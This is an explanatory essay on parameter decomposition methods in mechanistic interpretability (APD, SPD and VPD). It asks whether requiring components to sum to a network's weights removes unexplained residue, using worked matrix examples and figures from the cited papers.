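# Whether requiring components to sum to a network's weights removes the unexplained residue

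## How a network's weights are decomposed, and what can be left over

Parameter decomposition is a family of methods in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer trained neural networks. A network's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and even a small language model has tens of millions of them. Parameter decomposition splits the weights of the network under study (the target model) into simpler components that must add up to the original weights. Each component is a candidate for one of the network's mechanisms. Older methods approximate the signals that pass through a network, which leaves an error. Requiring the components to sum to the weights seems to remove this error, because no part of the weights is left out. Whether the unexplained part disappears or turns up somewhere else depends on what "unexplained" means.

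### Weights, activations and rank

A network processes its input in layers. The state at each layer is a list of numbers called activations. Multiplying a list x by a weight matrix W gives another list, y = Wx. The network applies nonlinear functions between these multiplications. A common one is the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations change with each input and, in a language model, with each token (the word or word fragment at one position in the text). *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) describes activations as representing information, and weights as reading it, transforming it and writing the result.

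The simplest nonzero matrix has rank one. It is the outer product uvᵀ of two vectors, and it turns an input x into u multiplied by the number v·x, which measures how much of the direction v the input contains. Cao and colleagues therefore treat v as the direction a component reads and u as the direction it writes. For example, v = (1, 1) and u = (3, 1) give a matrix with rows (3, 3) and (1, 1). The input (2, 5) yields v·x = 7 and the output (21, 7). The input (1, −1) yields v·x = 0, so deleting this piece of the weights would not change the output for such an input. Researchers call a whole or partial deletion of this kind an ablation.

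Every matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, and its rank is the smallest number needed. Many different sums can give the same matrix. For example, the two-by-two identity matrix, which leaves every input unchanged, is the sum of one rank-one matrix for the horizontal direction and one for the vertical, but any other pair of perpendicular directions also works. Cao and colleagues point out that the weights alone do not determine which rank-one matrices correspond to mechanisms the network uses.

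Superposition also complicates decomposition. Networks appear to represent more features than their activations have dimensions, and *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as concepts smeared across many neurons. For example, a plane can hold five features whose directions are 72 degrees apart. Each overlaps with its neighbors by cos 72°, about 0.31, but if few features occur at once, a ReLU with a suitable threshold can remove most of the interference. The matrix that writes these features into the plane has two rows and five columns, so its rank is at most two. But each column does a separate job, and a decomposition into two rank-one pieces could not show all five jobs. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) therefore allows more rank-one pieces than the rank of the matrix.

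### The error term in activation-based methods

Before parameter decomposition, the most popular approach was to decompose the activations. A sparse autoencoder encodes an activation vector x as a list of feature values, usually longer than x, with only a few values allowed to be nonzero. It then decodes that list into a reconstruction, a weighted sum of learned directions. Training brings the reconstruction closer to x but does not make the two equal. The difference, called the reconstruction error, is the part of the activation that no feature accounts for.

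A small total error can hide a large error in the part of interest. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with 64 active features at a time on a range of language models. Those for Qwen-2.5-7B reproduced 99.96 percent of the variance in the activations. But a few abnormally large activations put about 99.9 percent of that model's variance along a single direction, which is easy to reproduce. The same autoencoders missed 33 percent of the variance outside that direction. Across the models tested, the figure ranged from 12 to 33 percent. The autoencoders were fairly small, with four features per activation dimension, and larger ones would presumably miss less.

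A transcoder applies the same idea to a computation instead of a state. It is a wide, sparsely active substitute that researchers train to imitate the input-output behavior of a network layer. Ameisen and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, built cross-layer transcoders, whose features take their input at one layer and contribute to the output of that layer and later ones. They replaced the MLPs (the layers that contain a transformer's neurons) of an 18-layer language model with these transcoders. With the largest transcoder, the substitute model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 percent of the test prompts. The test was hard because it used only prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80 percent confident.

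A substitute that disagrees with the original model half the time is a poor basis for explaining it, so for each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues measure the transcoder's error at every layer and token position and add it back in. They also freeze the attention patterns (which determine how information moves between positions) and the normalization factors at their original values. The patched model then reproduces all the original activations and outputs exactly. The circuit diagram shows the corrections as "error nodes", which feed into other nodes but have no inputs of their own. Sometimes they make up much of the diagram. For one prompt, a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace the model's refusal back to its source.

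The patched model matches the original exactly by construction, and Ameisen and colleagues note that the two may still use different mechanisms. They tested this by perturbing the activations in both. One layer later the effects were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the discrepancies compounded over further layers.

Frozen attention leaves a second gap, which no error node marks. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later ends at "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The diagram links the earlier "Sally" to the prediction but doesn't show why the model attended to that word.

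### Parameter decomposition and its three aims

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue that transcoders have a more fundamental problem than the size of their error. A transcoder has a different functional form from the network it imitates, which makes it hard to relate its description of the computation to the weights and nonlinearities that perform it. Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead. All of a network's weight matrices can be laid end to end to form one long vector, which is a point in parameter space. A component is another vector in the same space, and it can span several layers.

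Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, argue that the parameter vector is the natural place to look for a network's mechanisms, because training builds them by adjusting it. If a network has stored the fact that the sky is blue, the neurons involved may be scattered over several layers, but they contend that a single direction in parameter space implements the fact. Changing the weights along that direction changes the output on inputs that call for the fact, while setting that part of the weights to zero should make no difference on any other input. This hypothesis about how networks work is contestable. Bushnaq and colleagues themselves remark that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

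Since endlessly many sets of vectors add up to the same weights, the method needs criteria for choosing among them. Braun and colleagues set three:

- Faithfulness: the components sum to the weights of the target model.
- Minimality: for any input, as few components as possible suffice to reproduce the network's behavior.
- Simplicity: each component contains as little computational machinery as possible, which they measure by the ranks of its matrices, added up over the layers.

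Each aim rules out a trivial way of meeting the other two. In episode 41 of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, in June 2025, Lee Sharkey, a co-author of the method, described taking the entire network as the only component. It sums to the original perfectly, and every input needs just one component, but nobody learns anything from it, so simplicity rules it out. Making every individual weight its own component would give very simple components that also sum perfectly, but an ordinary input would need a vast number of them, so minimality rules that out. Without faithfulness, the components could form some other network that happens to give the same outputs, since, as Braun and colleagues stress, networks that behave the same way can have different weights.

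In practice, training turns the aims into penalties and minimizes their weighted total. The aims therefore trade off against one another, as Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper. In the early methods, the "constraint" that the components sum to the network's weights was also a penalty, and the components met it approximately.

This line of work has produced three methods so far. Braun and colleagues at Apollo Research introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in January 2025. It learned components the size of the whole network and used gradients to estimate which ones the network needed for each input. In June 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey published stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), which instead used subcomponents, rank-one pieces of single weight matrices. It also replaced the gradient estimates with a learned prediction of causal importance,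 tested by random ablation. In May 2026, a larger team led from the interpretability company Goodfire followed with adversarial parameter decomposition (abbreviated VPD because APD was already in use). VPD adds a search for the combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents that are most damaging to ablate, and the team applied it to a whole four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It also makes the components sum exactly to the network's weights by counting whatever the subcomponents miss in each matrix as one more component.

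### Three kinds of residue

A component that consists of whatever the others missed looks much like an error node. One advantage of leftover weights is that they form a single fixed matrix that anyone can inspect, whereas an error node has to be computed again for every prompt. But the residue, the part a decomposition leaves unexplained, can also take forms other than leftover weights.

Residue in the weights is the part of the target model's weights that the learned components do not cover. If a matrix has 0.50 at some position and the components add up to 0.47 there, 0.03 is left over. Whole blocks of weights can also be left out of the decomposition. APD and SPD did not decompose the biases, the constants that a network adds after its multiplications. For VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues omitted the matrices that convert tokens into activations and activations back into tokens. By their count,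 those matrices hold about 39 million of the model's 67 million parameters, so even components that sum exactly to the decomposed weights cover less than half of the model.

Residue in the behavior is how much worse the network's output gets when it runs with only the components selected for an input. Bushnaq and colleagues ran their language model with only the subcomponents whose predicted causal importance was above zero. Its cross-entropy loss (a measure of prediction error) was 2.94, compared with 2.71 for the target model.

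The last kind of residue remains when we know which components an input needs but not what they compute together. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* of the VPD work shows a diagram for the prompt "the princess lost her crown". In it, one pathway seems to carry a signal of femaleness forward from "princess", and another detects "lost" and favors object pronouns. Together they lead the model to predict "her". The diagram gives the strength of each influence but not the function that combines them. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate the model's output from such a diagram without the model itself, and they do not claim to have explained the network's computational graph.

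These residues can occur separately. Sharkey's one-component decomposition covers all the weights and preserves all the behavior, but it leaves the whole computation unexplained. Leftover weights that read only from directions the activations never occupy have no effect on behavior. A low figure for one kind of residue is therefore weak evidence about the others until someone shows that they are linked.

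Constraining the sum is appealing because it guarantees that the real model can always be recovered by switching on every subcomponent, as Christensen and Smith (2025) observe in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, which extends SPD to a small transformer and to parts of GPT-2-small. In SPD, that recovery is only as exact as the sum, and it applies only when every subcomponent is on. An explanation of what the network does on a given input relies on a few components, and somebody still has to work out what those components compute. It remains to be determined which of the three residues a constraint on the sum can remove.

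## What summing to the original weights guarantees

The weight-sum constraint applies to all the components together. It does not restrict how a few of them behave without the others. The three methods enforce the constraint in different ways.

### How each method states the sum

APD starts with n components, P₁ to Pₙ, each a vector with as many entries as θ, the vector of all the target model's weights. The components start out random, and training moves their sum toward θ by reducing the mean squared error between the two, which is the squared difference averaged over all the weights. Braun and colleagues call this error the faithfulness loss.

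The simplicity penalty falls when the components' matrices get smaller, so training tends to shrink them, which conflicts with the requirement that they sum to the original weights. Suppose one component should supply a whole column of weights but ends up at 0.9 of the right length. Bushnaq and colleagues point out in the SPD paper that other components then have to make up the missing tenth, or the total falls short.

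SPD states the sum separately for each weight matrix W. It approximates W as u₁v₁ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ, where each term is a rank-one subcomponent. Its faithfulness loss is

(1/N) Σ (W − u₁v₁ᵀ − … − uₙvₙᵀ)²

where Σ runs over every entry of every matrix and N is the number of weights in the target model. SPD penalizes the causal importance of its subcomponents and not the size of their weights, which removes the pressure to shrink. The sum is still only a training target, though.

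VPD gets an exact total by definition. For each matrix, Bushnaq and colleagues define the Δ-component as

Δ = W − (u₁v₁ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ)

and count it as one more component. The subcomponents and Δ then add up to W whatever the subcomponents are. They would do so even before training, when the subcomponents are random and Δ has to contain everything the network learned. An exact sum in VPD is therefore no evidence that the subcomponents are any good. How much of W they cover depends on a separate penalty, the mean squared size of the entries of Δ. Its formula is the same as SPD's faithfulness loss, except that N counts only the weights that VPD decomposes.

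The penalty matters because Δ, unlike a subcomponent, can have a rank above one and so could hold a complicated computation. VPD always assigns Δ a causal importance of zero, so the ablation tests during training may remove it on any input. In theory, those tests alone should keep anything the model needs out of Δ, but they are imperfect in practice, so Bushnaq and colleagues added the penalty. What remains in Δ seems to matter little when all the subcomponents are on, since the model's loss is 2.72 without it and 2.71 with it.

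The sum leaves out the biases, which APD and SPD put into one component that is active on every input. In the toy model that compresses five features into two dimensions, this splits each feature's mechanism, which consists of a column of weights and one entry of the bias. Braun and colleagues acknowledge this, and the APD and SPD papers both note that the biases could be included in the sum as an extra column in each matrix.

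APD also did not decompose the matrices that carry data into and out of a toy model trained to compute x + ReLU(x). The x term bypasses the decomposed weights, so it reaches the output even with every component switched off. VPD keeps the matrices that convert tokens into activations and back at full strength in every test. When a selection of components reproduces a network's output, weights that no component describes have therefore helped produce it.

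### From all the components to a few

If the architecture is fixed, a network's output depends only on its input and its weights. So if the components sum exactly to the target model's weights θ, the network built from all of them gives the target model's output on every input, including inputs that never occurred in training. This guarantee is strong, but it applies to the full sum of the components, which is the same network the researchers set out to explain.

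An explanation for an input x keeps some components, which sum to K, and drops the rest, which sum to R. The explanation depends on the claim that a network with weights K behaves on x as the target model does. The constraint requires only that K + R equal the original weights θ, so any K can satisfy it as long as R makes up the difference.

Nonlinear functions in a network prevent the outputs of components from adding up the way their weights do, which makes the constraint less useful. Suppose a single weight of 1, followed by a ReLU, is split into 3 and −2. On an input of 1, the original weight gives an output of 1, while the two pieces give 3 and 0. Neither output matches the original, and their sum is 3. Without the ReLU, the outputs would add up to 1, but the first piece alone would still give 3.

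All three methods can split a weight into parts with opposite signs. In *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Filan remarked that it seems strange for a mechanism to consist of three times one weight minus two times another. Sharkey replied that if a network favors directions close to its individual neurons, the method should recover them, but he wasn't sure that any part of the objective explicitly encourages this. Braun and colleagues point out that singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix into rank-one pieces, also allows opposite signs and still produces meaningful parts. This is a fair defense of negative entries, but it doesn't help to decide which of the many possible cancellations reflect something in the network.

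Braun and colleagues define the whole family of methods by two conditions: the components sum to θ, and removing any combination of the unneeded ones leaves the output approximately unchanged. Their assumption of parameter linearity is the hypothesis that a network's mechanisms combine in this way. It holds approximately in their toy models, and they regard whether it holds in larger networks as an empirical question. Components that sum to θ exist for every network, so the hypothesis could be false of a network even when the sum is exact.

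### Many decompositions with the same sum

It is easy to find components that sum to the network's weights, θ. Any n − 1 vectors of the right length can be the first n − 1 components if the last is θ minus their total. The constraint determines one component once the others are chosen, but it doesn't restrict the others.

Requiring rank-one pieces narrows the choice without making it unique. The 2×2 identity matrix, for instance, can be split along any pair of perpendicular directions, which we can write as (cos t, sin t) and (−sin t, cos t) for an angle t. The outer product of each direction with itself gives two matrices with the rows

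- (cos² t, cos t sin t) and (cos t sin t, sin² t)
- (sin² t, −cos t sin t) and (−cos t sin t, cos² t)

The two matrices sum to the identity matrix because cos² t + sin² t = 1 and the off-diagonal entries cancel. At 45 degrees, one matrix has 0.5 in every position, and the other has 0.5 on the diagonal and −0.5 elsewhere. Since t can be any angle, there are infinitely many exact ways to split the identity.

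The directions do not have to be perpendicular. The matrix with rows (1, −1) and (0, 0) and the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 1) both have rank one, and they also add up to the identity. Many pairs work because a rank-one 2×2 matrix has three degrees of freedom, so two of them have six, and matching the four entries of the identity leaves two. Adding a third rank-one matrix leaves five. SPD and VPD both permit more subcomponents than the rank of the matrix, for good reason, but each extra subcomponent weakens the constraint that the sum places on the others.

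Some of the freedom in choosing components that sum to the original weights is harmless. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues put a 2×2 identity matrix in the middle of a toy model, and SPD split it into two rank-one subcomponents. They say that in a similar case with 50 subcomponents, the subcomponents need not line up with any particular set of directions. They argue this does not matter, because the subcomponents are always active together. Grouping them into one component gives the same matrix whichever subcomponents SPD found.

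This is convincing for pieces that always act together, but the sum doesn't show which inputs use which pieces, so it can't establish that they do. The grouping can be controversial even in a toy model, where one of two methods, APD and SPD, finds 100 mechanisms in an output matrix and the other finds just one.

Braun and colleagues made the stronger claim that requiring components to sum to the network's weights prevents feature splitting, in which larger dictionaries yield ever narrower features, whether or not the network treats them as separate. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are prone to this. For a layer that simply applies a linear map, a transcoder can keep adding such features and become sparser each time. APD can't do this, they argued, because the additional components would no longer sum to the original weights. The SPD paper repeats the argument.

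The argument overlooks the remainder. Suppose that a layer's weights are the 2×2 identity matrix and that its inputs always lie along one of four directions, (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) or (1, −1). For each direction, we can make a rank-one component that reproduces inputs along it:

| Input direction | Rows of its component |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) and (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) and (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) |
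| (1, −1) | (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5) |

Each input now needs only one component. The four components sum to twice the identity matrix, so we add a fifth, equal to minus the identity, to correct the total. No input needs the fifth component, so it never appears in the explanations. If we had kept only the components for (1, 0) and (0, 1), which sum to the identity without correction, the inputs along (1, 1) and (1, −1) would have needed both. Splitting makes the decomposition sparser and keeps the sum exact.

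The drawback is that no single component gives the correct output for the new input (2, 1), which is (2, 1). The component for (1, 1), for example, gives (1.5, 1.5).

In the 2026 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues give a different reason to expect parameter decomposition to avoid feature splitting: unneeded components must be removable in any combination. The example supports this change of reason, because the sum can't prevent splitting when a spare component can absorb the excess.

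### A lookup table that sums to the network

Bushnaq and colleagues themselves describe the extreme version of this problem, in which a decomposition has a separate low-rank component for every datapoint in the training set. Each component's weights can be anything, as long as a network with only those weights gives exactly the target model's output on that datapoint. The component gets a causal importance of 1 there and 0 on every other input. The decomposition then reproduces the target model's output on the whole training set with only one component per datapoint.

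The invented components would not normally sum to the target model's weights, but this is easy to fix. If there are X datapoints, with components θ₁ to θ_X, one more component supplies the difference:

θ_{X+1} = θ − (θ₁ + … + θ_X)

The component that holds the part of the original weights missing from the other components has a causal importance of 0 on every datapoint. Because it counts as an ordinary component, the components already sum exactly to the original weights. Δ, the difference between the original weights and that sum, is therefore zero, and so is the penalty on its size.

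Someone could construct the first X components using only the target model's outputs. These components form a giant lookup table of the training data. They would not generalize to new inputs, and they contain no information about how the model computes its answers. Only the last component depends on the model's actual weights, and none of the explanations includes it.

Braun and colleagues had described a similar loophole in 2025, with tasks in place of datapoints. Their hypothetical components are expert networks, each of which performs one of the target model's tasks, possibly in a way unrelated to how the target model does it. One last component again equals θ minus all the others, so the total is exact. On any one task, a single expert is enough to match the target model's performance.

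Limiting the pieces to rank one would not keep the leftover matrix out, because enough rank-one pieces can add up to any matrix. Limiting their number helps more. VPD used 38,912 subcomponents for the language model, while a single evaluation batch of 128 texts with 512 tokens each has 65,536 token positions, so a literal table with an entry for every position would not fit. But a decomposition could still memorize groups of similar inputs, and checking the sum would not reveal this. To exclude such tables, both papers require that removing unneeded components in any combination leave the output intact.

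### Small errors in the weights, large errors in the output

The loopholes so far involve exact sums. In APD and SPD, and in VPD without Δ, the sum is approximate, and a small error in the weights can have a large effect on the output. For example, if a matrix has rows (0.5, 0.01) and (0, 0.5), and the components cover everything except the 0.01, the mean squared error over the four entries is 0.000025. For the input (1, 100), the original matrix gives (1.5, 50), but the components give (0.5, 50), so the first output loses two thirds of its value.

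An error can also be large and harmless. If the components leave out a weight of 1 in a 2×2 matrix, the mean squared error is 0.25, which is 10,000 times as large. But the output does not change if the activation that this weight multiplies is always zero.

The faithfulness loss does not depend on the activations. If D is the part of a weight matrix that the components miss, and x is the vector of incoming activations, the error in the layer's output is Dx. Suppose, for simplicity, that the activations vary independently around zero. The average squared length of Dx is then the sum of the squared entries of D, each multiplied by the average square of the activation it acts on. The faithfulness loss leaves out that multiplication. Later layers can then amplify or cancel the output error.

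An activation of 100 is plausible, since some language models, such as Qwen-2.5-7B, have a few abnormally large activations. Normalization provides some protection. The VPD language model rescales lists of 768 activations to a root mean square of 1, so none can exceed the square root of 768, about 28, unless a learned factor then enlarges it. But a standard transformer does not normalize the input to every matrix.

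Averaging over a large network also makes local errors hard to see. VPD decomposed about 28 million weights, so a missing weight of 1 would add less than 0.00000004 to the mean squared error, even if some output depended on it. Checking whether an approximate sum is close enough requires running the network without the leftover weights and measuring what changes.

### What the constraint contributes

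Requiring components to sum to the target model's weights ties them to that particular network, which matching its behavior does not. Components that sum to the weights must reproduce the model's behavior when they are all on, but different weights can produce the same behavior. For example, a neuron with an incoming weight of 2, a ReLU and an outgoing weight of 0.5 outputs 0.5 × 2x = x for a positive input x, and 0 for a negative input. A neuron with both weights equal to 1 gives the same output for every input, but the mean squared error between the two neurons' weights is 0.625.

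The difference matters when changing the network. If 1 is added to the incoming weight, then on an input of 1 the first neuron outputs 1.5 and the second outputs 2, so an explanation based on the wrong neuron would predict the wrong result. When Bushnaq and colleagues edited their language model by hand, they subtracted one subcomponent from the original matrix and added another that reads from the same direction but writes to a different one. The subtraction makes sense only if the subcomponent describes something actually in the matrix.

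Parameter decomposition also keeps the components in the original architecture. Bushnaq and colleagues describe these components as a different set of coordinates for the same weights. Any combination of them is a set of weights the original architecture could have. A transcoder, by contrast, may perform computations that the layer it replaces could not.

This advantage comes mostly from working with weights, and components that didn't sum to the original weights would have it too. It is also limited, because VPD's tests can remove different subcomponents at different token positions. The ablated model then applies different matrices to different tokens of the same text, whereas the original applies the same matrix to every token.

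An explicit total makes omissions easier to locate. Subtracting the components from the original weights shows which matrix contains the leftover weights and which directions they read and write. Requiring the components to sum to the original weights also prevents double counting. If two components contain the same weight of 0.5, the total is 1, and another component has to contain −0.5 to correct it.

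Corrections of this kind could reveal a lookup table. In the example with four input directions, the component that made the sum exact was minus the identity matrix. It was as large as the whole layer but was not needed for any input. A large component that is never important is therefore a warning sign that researchers can search for. In SPD's toy model with five features, the 15 spare subcomponents had negligible weights, which suggests that they did not contain a correction. In VPD's language model, researchers would need to check the roughly 29,000 subcomponents that are almost never important.

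The sum also gives ablation experiments a reliable baseline. With no components removed, the network is the target model, so any change in the output must come from the ablation. If the components added up to some other network, part of the change could come from the mismatch between that network and the target model.

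## Minimality: selecting the components an input needs

The weight-sum constraint is the same for every input, but different inputs need different components, so each method has to select components in some other way.

### Gradient attributions and top-k in APD

The most direct way to learn which components an input needs would be to remove them in every possible combination and run the network each time. Braun and colleagues used 130 components for one toy model, which allows more than 10³⁹ combinations. APD instead estimates each component's effect from gradients, the rates at which the outputs change as each weight changes. If the network has d outputs f₁ to f_d, the attribution of component P on input x is

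A(x) = √( (1/d) Σₒ (Σᵢ Pᵢ · ∂fₒ/∂θᵢ)² )

where i runs over the weights and o over the outputs. The inner sum estimates how much one output would change without P, and the rest of the formula averages over the outputs. The calculation takes one forward pass through the target model and one backward pass per output.

APD then keeps the components with the highest attributions. It uses batch top-k, which fixes the total number kept across a batch at an average of k per input, so one input can use more components than another. APD sums the components kept for an input and runs the network again with only those weights. The loss is the difference between this output and the target model's, and training adjusts the kept components to reduce it. In some experiments Braun and colleagues also matched some of the hidden activations, since the components could otherwise learn to produce the right output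 by a different computation.

The choice of k affects what the components learn. If k is too high, APD runs components that the input does not need. The loss depends only on their combined output, so a computation that belongs in one component can spread across several. Braun and colleagues observed this for one input feature in a toy model. If k is too low, training pushes one component to perform computations that belong in two.

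Even if k matches the average number of components an input needs, most batches will need more or fewer components than APD selects. Suppose that 100 features each occur independently in an input with probability 0.01, that each needs one component, and that a batch has 2,048 inputs. The batch then needs 2,048 components on average, but the number typically varies by about 45 either way. With k = 1, APD would always select exactly 2,048.

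Wrong attributions cause a similar problem. Gradient-based attributions can be wrong because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and removing a component can be a large change. For example, suppose an attention head chooses between two positions with scores of 10 and 0, and one component supplies the whole score of 10. The head gives the first position a weight of 0.99995. The gradient there is tiny, so the estimated effect of removing the component is about 0.0005. But without the component both scores are 0 and the weight falls to 0.5, a drop about a thousand times larger than the estimate.

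APD might therefore leave out a component that the input needs and select another instead. The output loss then trains the substitute to do what the omitted component should have done, as Bushnaq and colleagues point out in the SPD paper. That loss doesn't correct the omitted component, because gradients flow only through the selected ones. Training also tends to raise the attributions of the components APD selects, so an early mistake could reinforce itself.

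### Predicted causal importance in SPD

SPD drops both k and the gradient attributions. Bushnaq and colleagues define a subcomponent's causal importance, g, by how far one can ablate it on a given input without changing the output. The ablation mask may take any value from g to 1. For example, an importance of 0.95 means that removing up to 5 percent of the subcomponent should not significantly change the output.

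Measuring g directly would again take too many runs, so SPD learns to predict it. Each subcomponent uvᵀ has its own small neural network, with one hidden layer of 16 neurons in most of the experiments. Its only input is v·a, where a is the list of activations that enter the weight matrix in the target model. SPD clips the small network's output to between 0 and 1 and uses it as g. During training, SPD draws a random mask between g and 1 for each subcomponent, runs the full network with the masked subcomponents, and compares the output with the target model's. If they differ too much, training can raise g or change the subcomponents.

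If training used only this comparison, the predictor could give every subcomponent an importance of 1 on every input. Nothing would then be ablated, and the output would match the original network's as closely as the sum of the subcomponents allowed. SPD therefore adds a penalty, Σ|g|^p, where g is a subcomponent's importance and the sum runs over all subcomponents. The researchers choose the penalty's coefficient.

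The toy experiments used p = 1 or p = 2. A value above 1 would be a mistake in a sparse autoencoder, because splitting a feature of strength 1 into two of strength 0.5 would lower the penalty at p = 2 from 1 to 0.5. But if SPD splits a needed subcomponent into two halves, the network still needs both in full, so each half has an importance of 1 and the penalty rises from 1 to 2.

The number of active subcomponents can now differ between inputs, with no fixed total. Mistakes are also easier to correct than in APD, because a random mask is almost never exactly 0. Even a subcomponent with an importance of 0 therefore usually takes part in the run and receives gradients.

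### A shared predictor in VPD

Each of SPD's predictors receives only v·a, so two inputs with the same v·a must get the same importance, even if later layers use the subcomponent's output on only one of them. The subcomponent must then be kept on both inputs or be removable on both. Bushnaq and colleagues recognized in the SPD paper that some subcomponents might therefore count as active when they aren't needed.

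VPD replaces the separate predictors with a single transformer. At each token position, the transformer takes in the 27,648 activations that enter the 24 decomposed matrices and outputs an importance for every subcomponent. It can use later tokens, which the target model cannot. This is reasonable because work done at one token may matter only for a prediction at a later one. In "the princess lost her crown", the signal from "princess" helps with a prediction made at "lost".

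The dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues give for this transformer imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as in the whole target model. In the SPD paper they argue that the method should work with any way of predicting importances, however complicated. A complicated encoder is more worrying in a sparse autoencoder, because it might pick out a feature that the network does not represent. This is a fair defense of the subcomponents, since the ablations test each predicted importance regardless of how it was predicted. But the rule for when a subcomponent matters is now inside a network much larger than the one under study. The decomposition does not explain that rule, so the rule adds to the residue in the account of the computation.

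VPD also lowers the penalty's exponent p steadily during training, from 2.0 to 0.4. At p = 2, an importance of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the penalty, so there is little pressure to reduce it further. At p = 0.4, it adds about 0.4. As p falls, the penalty gets closer to a count of the subcomponents with an importance above zero. VPD starts with a high p because training is easier there.

### An example with three subcomponents

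Suppose that a weight matrix is exactly the sum of three subcomponents, A, B and C. On a certain input they contribute 4, 1 and 0 to a single output, which is therefore 5. For simplicity, nothing nonlinear follows. The predictor assigns these importances:

| Subcomponent | Contribution | Causal importance | Permitted masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 1 only |
| B | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 to 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 |

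SPD computes each mask as g + (1 − g)r, where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If r is 0.5 for all three components, the masks are 1, 0.85 and 0.5, and the output is 4.85. Across all permitted masks, the output ranges from 4.7 to 5. With p = 1, the penalty is 1.7 times its coefficient.

The importances are not part of the sum of the subcomponents, so A, B and C still add up to the original matrix however wrong the predictor's values are.

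If A gets an importance of 0, the explanation leaves A out and yields an output of at most 1 instead of 5, which is residue in the behavior. If C gets an importance of 1, the output stays correct, but the explanation lists three subcomponents when two are enough. The reader then has to study C even though it contributes nothing.

B's importance of 0.7 is harder to interpret. L0 counts B as fully active, although the network can supposedly do without 30% of it. The output is 5 if we keep every component with an importance above zero, 4.7 if we use the importances as masks, and 4 if we use a cut-off of 0.8, which removes B.

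Bushnaq and colleagues tried such options on their language model. The cross-entropy loss was 2.94 when they kept every subcomponent with an importance above 0, 2.99 when they used the importances as masks, and 3.02 when they kept only subcomponents with an importance above 0.5. The 0.5 cut-off breaks the rule enforced in training, because it completely removes a subcomponent with an importance of 0.4, for example, whose mask was never supposed to fall below 0.4. The loss is still only 0.08 higher than with the cut-off at 0, which suggests that the intermediate values account for little of the behavior.

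Keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above 0 raised the loss by 0.23 over the target model's. About 0.22 of that increase came from leaving out the other subcomponents, and only about 0.01 came from weights that the full set of subcomponents did not cover.

Redundancy can also make a selection misleading. Networks sometimes compensate when part of a computation is missing, and Bushnaq and colleagues note in the SPD paper that the output may then survive the loss of a causally important subcomponent. If either of two subcomponents is enough to produce an output, the shortest explanation lists only one. That explanation reproduces the output on this input but would mislead someone who wanted to disable the behavior.

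### Trading brevity for accuracy

The weight on the penalty determines how much error is acceptable in exchange for a shorter explanation. Take subcomponent B again, with A fixed at full strength, and measure the error by its square. If B contributes b and its mask is random between g and 1, the average squared error is b²(1 − g)²/3. Adding the penalty at p = 1 with weight β gives

b²(1 − g)²/3 + βg

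This is smallest at g = 1 − 3β/(2b²), or at 0 if that number is negative. For b = 1, the results are:

| Penalty weight β | Best importance for B | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.0003 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.33 |

B's role in the network is the same in every row, so an importance of 0.7 depends on both the network and the penalty weight. If the penalty weight is high enough, B disappears from the explanation.

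In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues describe an idealized setting in which batches introduce no noise, arithmetic has unlimited precision and inactive mechanisms have no effect on the output. In that setting, a weight infinitesimally above zero should be enough to make the desired decomposition the best solution. The example agrees with this, since B's importance approaches 1 as β approaches zero, while C's stays at 0 because keeping C would increase the loss with no benefit.

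Actual training meets none of these conditions. Larger batches and more precise arithmetic could reduce the first two problems, but the third comes from the network itself. Mechanisms in superposition overlap, so the inactive ones add small amounts of interference to the output. In the 2026 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues accept that inactive circuits are somewhat involved in computing the output.

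If C contributed 0.05 instead of 0, its importance would fall to 0 only when β reached about 0.0017. B disappears at about 0.67, so a wide range of penalty weights would still remove C and keep at least part of B. This fits the SPD paper's description of the penalty weight as much more forgiving than k. But a language model may well have contributions of every size between 0.05 and 1. Then there would be no gap for the cut-off, and the choice of weight would determine which contributions count as noise. The assessment changed with VPD, where Bushnaq and colleagues call the weight "typically one of the most sensitive hyperparameters". Too high a value gives poor reconstruction, and too low a value leaves too many subcomponents active at once.

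The SPD paper offers some practical ways to choose the weight on minimality. Researchers can estimate how much error could plausibly come from interference and accept no more than that. They can also insert a known mechanism, such as an identity matrix, into a language model and check whether the decomposition recovers it. If hardly any importances reach 1 on most inputs, the weight is probably too high. These checks are sensible, but several values of the weight could pass them.

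A figure for lost behavior therefore means little without the corresponding L0. VPD has a loss of 2.94 with an average of 205 subcomponents per token position. For the same target model, a higher penalty weight would probably give fewer subcomponents and a larger loss, while meeting the weight-sum constraint equally well.

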